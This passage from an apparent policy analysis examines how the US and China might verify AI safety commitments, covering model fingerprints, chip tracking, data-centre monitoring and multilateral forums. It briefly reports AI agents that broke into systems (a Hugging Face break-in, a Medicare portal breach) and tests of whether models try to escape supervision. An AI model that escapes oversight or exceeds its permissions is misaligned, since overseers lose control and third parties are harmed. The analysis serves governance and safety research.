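The dispute over what counts as misuse also complicates sharing information about filters. Guest and Williams note that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American company that explained how to block requests for nerve agents might also help China block political questions.

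The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) expresses much less concern about leaks from alignment research. It calls on both governments to publish their latest work on alignment and control, and says the United States might gain from publishing some of its work even if China did not reciprocate, because a Chinese model built with better methods would be less likely to escape. This argument is persuasive for techniques that detect or stop bad behaviour, but less so for techniques that make a model do what its user wants, since those also make the model easier to sell or to use in a weapon.

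China may have less to offer in return. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the Shanghai conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. But because they focus on compliance, they might adopt a published method quickly if a regulator required it.

### What would an outsider see?

The four promises below require very different amounts of access.

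| Promise | What an outsider could observe | What inspectors would need | How a party might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Published results and the behaviour of public models | Test records, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Test a weaker version, or train a model on the questions |
| Maintain misuse safeguards | How a public model answers dangerous requests | Records of how the company screens customers and responds to abuse | Apply stricter safeguards to known testers |
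| Report incidents | Damage outside the developer's network | Records of what agents did, and staff who can speak freely | Classify a serious incident as minor, or avoid looking for one |
| Limit or slow training | Large buildings, power supplies and some chip sales | Access to data centres, chips and records of their work | Hide chips, or describe training as something else |

A promise to test models is fairly easy to check if both sides agree on the test. A developer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from a model's weights. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the model, but it doesn't reveal the weights. If the fingerprint of the model on the developer's servers matches the one in the test record, the developer has released the model it tested. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "verifiable audit" for an audit whose results others can confirm, and they cite early experiments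 that also keep the test questions private.

Someone still has to run the tests, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI safety association did not appear to be set up to do so. The United States has testers, but the framework under which the Trump administration reviews models is secret, so a Chinese official can't check whether Washington has kept a promise to apply it.

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked in a post why Washington wanted China to restrict models before it had opened American companies, including Anthropic, to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met this demand, because state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems overstated, since a future law and a secret framework give Beijing little to check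 now.

A promise to test models before release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, because the models involved were running inside OpenAI. To cover loss of control, the promise would have to apply before a developer gives a new model tools and lets it work on its own, even internally.

Outsiders can test some of a public model's safeguards by asking for help it is supposed to refuse. A company could apply stricter safeguards to testers it recognizes, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and several languages. But Chinese testers would still have no access to restricted American models such as Mythos 5.

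The main difficulty with incident reports is that a year without any could mean that a country's developers were careful, that they hid their accidents, or that they didn't know about them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by searching old records, so a promise to report incidents should include a duty to search for them. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident so that the two countries' records can be compared. Existing public databases rely on news stories and miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

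If one government fails to report, the other is no worse off than it would be without a reporting channel. A government that cheats on a training limit, however, may pull ahead.

### Counting chips

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and most proposals for checking a training limit rely on this. The amount of computation in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the developer can use, and how long they run.

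Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report their training runs. A chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A country that hid 50,000 of these chips could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in 58 days. With 5,000 chips it would need about 19 months, and with 500 chips nearly 16 years.

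*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study, recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, because such centres are hard to find. Inspectors would start from manufacturers' sales records, then visit data centres to confirm that the chips are there. They can lose track of a few hundred chips without much harm, but not of tens of thousands. The study also discusses training spread across many places, which would make each site less conspicuous.

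The choice of limit matters as much as the count. If researchers found a way to get the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the country with 5,000 hidden chips could have its model in 58 days without exceeding the limit. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule keeps anyone safe.

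### Watching data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Power meters can show how much computing a data centre is doing, but a high reading may only mean that many customers are using a chatbot. The owner would therefore declare what it had run, and inspectors would compare the declared work with the meter readings. If the readings indicated 100 units of work and the declared jobs accounted for 70, the owner would have to explain the other 30.

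Inspectors could also ask the owner to repeat a small, randomly chosen part of a declared training run on a computer that both governments trust. If the results matched, the declaration would be more believable. A more revealing method would be to attach a *network tap*, a device that records the data passing between chips. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so the traffic would be hard to disguise as thousands of separate customer requests.

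That traffic could also reveal the model. Baker and colleagues propose analysing it on small, jointly secured computers, so that inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was true. Nobody has yet built everything this would require. The developers would need sensors and casings that nobody could secretly alter, and the inspectors would need a way to detect data designed to fool the check.

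### Inspectors, witnesses and records on the chip

People are the least technical source of evidence. Inspectors can interview engineers, governments can protect staff who report violations, and intelligence agencies can look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready because governments have used them before and need no new equipment. But their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer at a secret military laboratory in either country would take a great risk by speaking to a foreign inspector.

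Some proposals go much further than interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not reliably check. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that the chips stayed off. The draft compares this to the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses alongside visits to nuclear sites. The United States and China are far from accepting such powers over their private data centres.

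Finally, each chip could log traces of its work for later analysis, with the logs protected against tampering. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the clearest view of how developers use chips. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but existing chips that lack them may need replacing.

Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the chips. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that the conditions attached to American chip sales have increased Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. The draft treaty would add to Beijing's concern because it also envisages chips that an international council could disable remotely. American inspectors would have just as much reason to doubt records from a Huawei chip.

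Baker and colleagues based their assessment, which had not been formally peer reviewed, on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier work. They found a plausible way around every technical obstacle, but they expect that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could defeat the methods that rely on chips and sensors. A year later, in June 2026, the Fudan centre wrote that there were still no uniform standards ready for use and no independent body to apply them. The 2025 study of verification mechanisms adds that very capable AI might help a country defeat the checks, so waiting for better technology could also make the problem harder.

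### Should the two governments discuss slowing down?

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI that helps build its own successors faster than people can understand them. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, did not explain how anyone would control the pace.

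In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators with permanent access could see much more than a foreign tester with a public account. But if American companies chose all the evaluators, Beijing would have little reason to trust their reports.

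The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments could discuss the pace of AI development without trusting each other, because both would suffer if people lost control of AI. It suspects that the Communist Party worries less about Chinese laboratories than about an American one releasing a dangerous model too soon under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a strong interest in learning how Washington supervises its companies. The Center suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, at which Chinese officials could ask questions.

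It listed five hoped-for results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI, a working group on the pace of AI development, a joint commitment to publish alignment research, and a statement by the two presidents. The phrase "genuine security threat" came from the Chinese state broadcaster, which wanted to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". The September summit produced the emergency line, but no published definition and nothing about slowing AI development.

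Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." By pausing, the leading country would give up part of an advantage that it might never recover. This is the same logic as in the restraint game described earlier. Better verification would help only if it caught cheating soon enough for the other side to respond.

China also has reasons to refuse a slowdown. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A country that close to catching up rarely wants to slow down. Other tests have found a wider gap, which would give China a different reason to refuse, since a freeze would preserve the American lead.

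Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance doubts that anyone could enforce a slowdown. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by the centre, notes that a company can announce a pause and continue training in a private data centre. Eight American technology companies have agreed to put their advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Chinese inspectors could not access. Models may also go through several generations while diplomats negotiate. Anthropic had acknowledged that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and wanted any pause to cover leading laboratories in several countries.

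The article is equally sceptical of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown on 4 June and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Its warnings might also have advertised how advanced its models were. OpenAI's Sam Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and the Chinese foreign ministry later made a similar complaint about "fearmongering".

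Amodei's support for export controls adds to the suspicion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay from June in which he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, and Chinese officials have also warned about escaped agents. The better response to doubtful motives is to ask for a rule that would bind the company proposing it.

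MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in favour of international coordination as encouraging signs, including Xi's Shanghai speech. The speech is a good reason to raise the subject, but Xi did not say that foreign inspectors could do the monitoring he called for, or that China would accept a limit on training.

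### Cai Cuihong's conditions

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), a China Daily article from the week of the Beijing summit, gives three conditions for AI guardrails, which suggest what a Chinese negotiator might accept. Cai Cuihong is a professor of American studies at Fudan University and deputy director of its AI governance centre.

The first is reciprocity. She writes that China can compare test methods, agree on terms for risks and exchange information about safety incidents, but won't accept a process in which one country writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. She opposes treating American test results as an international standard and using safety as an excuse for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

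Cai's next condition is boundaries. She would discuss cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, but she doesn't want security rules to spread to ordinary civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her last condition is openness, meaning that a few technological powers should not write the rules alone.

She gave more detail that August in Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said the two sides could look for common ways to test whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or whether an agent departs from its instructions. They could also notify each other of serious model failures. She did not expect near-term cooperation on core models, training data, advanced chips or military uses.

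Cai does not speak for the government. Her refusal of audits is not unique to China, since OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't want Chinese inspectors reading their weights either. Her conditions would still allow fingerprints, common test formats and matching reports. Network taps and on-chip records would be much harder to reconcile with those conditions, even if they gave inspectors only a yes or no, because somebody would have to install them around the most advanced chips. A training limit checked under American rules with American equipment would fail her first condition completely.

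### Matching the promises to the risks

Safeguards against misuse do less to prevent loss of control. Refusals, customer checks and protected weights make it harder for a criminal to get help from a model, and outsiders can check at least the refusals by sampling them. Protecting weights also makes it harder for a thief to run a model without supervision, but none of these measures reliably stops an AI agent that is already exceeding its permissions inside a laboratory.

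A limit on training mainly addresses loss of control. It could delay systems that nobody understands, but would do little to stop a terrorist from using a model that already exists. It is also the hardest of the four promises to check, and the one that would most disadvantage a country that kept it alone. For now, the two governments could discuss what they would need to see before slowing down, and test the verification equipment at data centres that do no sensitive work.

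Testing and incident reporting can help with both misuse and loss of control. An evaluator can test in the same session whether a model helps with nerve agents and whether it tries to escape supervision. The governments should share more detail about the second test than the first, since a method for detecting escape is less useful to a rival as a weapon. Incident reports cover both risks because, as in the hospital example, officials can send them before they know what caused the incident.

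## Would more countries at the table help?

Including more countries would help most with safeguards against misuse, because every country with a capable AI developer needs to adopt them. It would help least with limits on the most advanced systems, because few countries can build them. So far, countries at large meetings have described the dangers of AI in some detail but committed to little. The United States and China have bilaterally agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, though without specifying any danger.

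### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

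The United States and China could both accept this because neither had to say which risk mattered more. The signatories also agreed that their policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China could keep treating hostile political content as a danger while the United States kept protecting much of it as speech. The signatories did not have to decide how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it.

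Ministers tried to be more exact in Seoul six months later. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised severe risks from models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds for such risks ready for the next summit, in Paris.

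The United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that Chinese officials took part in that day's discussions, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China did not join the agreement. China's reason is unclear. Chinese officials may have disliked the plan to share test data through AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting and not to the leaders' session, which Chinese officials may also have resented. The wording on weapons was probably not the obstacle, since Beijing's initiative of October 2023 had named terrorists and criminal gangs.

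The two countries reversed roles in Paris in February 2025, when China signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States refused. The statement set no thresholds.

Beijing may sometimes find it easier to agree with Washington alone. At a meeting on military AI in September 2024, also in Seoul, about 60 countries promised to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China declined to join them, but two months later in Lima it agreed to a narrower sentence with the United States. The narrower wording may have mattered as much as the smaller number of parties.

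### Two resolutions in 2024

At the United Nations, the United States and China have each supported a resolution the other proposed. American diplomats led the work on *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the General Assembly adopted without a vote that March. The draft warned of "malicious actors" and damage to "information integrity", but most of it dealt with general safeguards and with helping poorer countries use AI. It also encouraged labels that let people recognise AI-generated content.

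In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Capacity-building here means training, equipment and research links for countries that lack them. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their part, then criticised a US Treasury plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

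Fu's two remarks help explain how the resolution passed. It called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which a Chinese diplomat could cite against export controls. But it recommended transfers of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so the United States could support it and still refuse to sell chips. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

Both resolutions excluded military AI. The UN General Assembly covers it in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. This division makes drafting easier but works badly for AI incidents, because officials may not know at first whether an army was responsible.

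### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with at most two from any country, that publishes a yearly assessment of AI's benefits and risks. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither body deals with military AI.

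Adoption without a vote shows only that no country insisted on one. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Later that month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Touts Panel for 'Human Control' of AI at Global Summit*.

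This objection to the panel is weak because the panel can't tell any government what to do and has as many American members as Chinese ones. It applies better to the Dialogue, whose co-chairs must consult governments in 2027 to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those consultations could become a real negotiation, and the new co-chairs were already planning for them in November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Assembly can then reconsider whether to keep both bodies.

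When the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel might eventually help with the disagreement at the centre of the restraint game, because two governments with different estimates of the chance of an accident need evidence from people who work for neither of them. But the panel only reviews existing research, and companies keep much of the best evidence private.

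### China's plan and its new organisation

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published in July, made the UN "the main channel" for implementing the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. It also called for respect for national sovereignty and fewer barriers to technology. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan, which told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

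At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Although Beijing emphasises the UN, WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

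The United States has not joined WAICO. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports that no other member of the G7 group of rich democracies and no EU country signed in July. WAICO's priorities are training and access to AI, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. Most members have little advanced AI of their own, and SESEC leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese rules. Tsinghua scholars emphasise the representation WAICO gives developing countries, and CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions 5,000 training places for them.

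WAICO's council can create working groups, so it could take up incident reporting or DNA screening. But the United States is not a member, and an American official who wanted to cooperate with Beijing would have little reason to do so through a Chinese-led organisation.

### How the texts describe the risks

| Text | Loss of control | Weapons and other misuse | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 (both signed) | "Unintended issues of control" | "Intentional misuse"; cybersecurity and biotechnology, but no weapons | "Disinformation" |
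| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 (both supported) | Not named; "human oversight" of automated decisions | "Malicious actors"; no weapons | "Information integrity"; labels for AI content |
| Seoul, May 2024 (China did not sign) | Models that "evade human oversight" | "Chemical or biological weapons" in the hands of non-state actors | Not named |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 (both supported) | Not named | "Improper or malicious" use; no weapons | Not named; linguistic and cultural diversity |
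| UN panel and Dialogue, August 2025 (adopted without a vote) | Not named; "robust human oversight" | Not named | Not named; "cultural, linguistic" effects |
| China's Action Plan, July 2025 | "Controllability" | "Misuse and abuse"; no weapons | Not named; tracing of AI services |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026, in China's official summary | Not named | Not named | Not named |

China did not sign the statement that describes both risks most precisely. The terms "controllability" and "human oversight" are too broad to replace that description, since a country could apply either one to a chatbot that breaks its censorship rules. China's official summary of the WAICO agreement, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), promises only that AI will develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

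### What other countries want

Many governments have avoided choosing a side. Indonesia and Kenya signed the Seoul statement and later joined WAICO, and Brazil has joined both the Bletchley Declaration and WAICO. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN panel over American objections. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the agreement to create the panel as a milestone.

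Countries without advanced AI companies have good reason to want a say. Australia had no part in building the agent that broke into its Medicare portal, and heard about the breach almost twelve weeks later. Such a country would gain a lot from an incident channel and could supply it with useful evidence. Its support would also make a rule harder to dismiss as an American or Chinese scheme.

But a larger meeting brings more demands. If Washington and Beijing proposed that every government stop its AI developers from helping anyone build a biological weapon, a country with no developers would have nothing to stop. Its diplomats might reasonably ask for something it needs, such as cheaper computing power or help in detecting epidemics. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to models and computing power and criticised sanctions. Tehran Times' *Iran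 proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that he also blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school. The United States would not accept a deal on biological weapons that also loosened sanctions on Iran.

Other governments would try to add rules on content, as Russia did in its early draft of the UN cybercrime convention. Wars also make agreement harder. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the scientific panel because one of the 40 experts was Russian.

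Small meetings have critics too. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts the UN's work with a G7 summit in June where heads of state met technology executives while everyone else looked on. She compares AI to aviation, which became much safer after governments agreed on common rules in 1944. The comparison is encouraging for incident reports and technical tests, but airlines needed common rules to fly abroad, and AI companies can already sell their models in most countries without them.

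### Three routes to a wider agreement

The United States and China could first make a deal between themselves, then open it to other countries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other countries then won promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. Even so, China and France did not join until 1992.

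This route suits the incident channel, and therefore the smaller failures of control that are likely to trigger it. The two governments could agree on a format for the first notice and test it, then let Australia or Singapore name a contact and use the same format. At the start, only the United States or China could block the deal. Other countries might still refuse to join rules they had not helped to write, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan has already objected to a few technological powers writing the rules alone. Bessent's promise to base the arrangements on American values would make that objection harder to answer.

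A UN process suits biological and chemical misuse best, because almost every country already accepts that terrorists should not have these weapons. The General Assembly could recommend safeguards by majority vote, though the United States could ignore the result. The Security Council could require safeguards, as it required controls on the weapons themselves in Resolution 1540. The United States proposed that resolution, so an American official could argue that requiring each government to supervise its own developers is not "global governance". Any of the five permanent members, including Russia, could veto a new resolution. Loss of control is much less suited to this route, since most of the governments voting would have no advanced AI laboratories to supervise.

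The last route is a small group of countries with leading AI developers. Besides the United States and China, it might include Britain, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Such a group suits agreements on cyber misuse, especially on common tests and short delays before the release of open-weight models, because criminals can move to whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards. If the superpowers ever agreed to limit training, they would also need these countries to join, or developers there could keep training beyond the limit.

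The group should still be as small as the risk allows. In the earlier weakest-link example, a country should adopt safeguards if it sees more than a one in eight chance that every other country that matters will adopt them. If there are five other countries and each independently has an 80% chance of adopting safeguards, the chance that all five do is about 33%, so the country should adopt them too. If each has a 60% chance, the chance that all five do falls to about 8%, and the country should wait. Adding a country without a capable model makes agreement harder and doesn't reduce the criminals' options.

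Any member with a popular open model could block a rule on releases by refusing to apply it. Membership would be a problem even before that, because most of the obvious candidates are American allies and China would expect them to outvote it. Requiring everyone's consent for decisions would reassure Beijing but give every member a veto. Washington might not want China to take part at all. Lovelace promised American support for "like-minded nations working together", and the existing network of government AI testing institutes, which Finlay wants to strengthen, does not include China.
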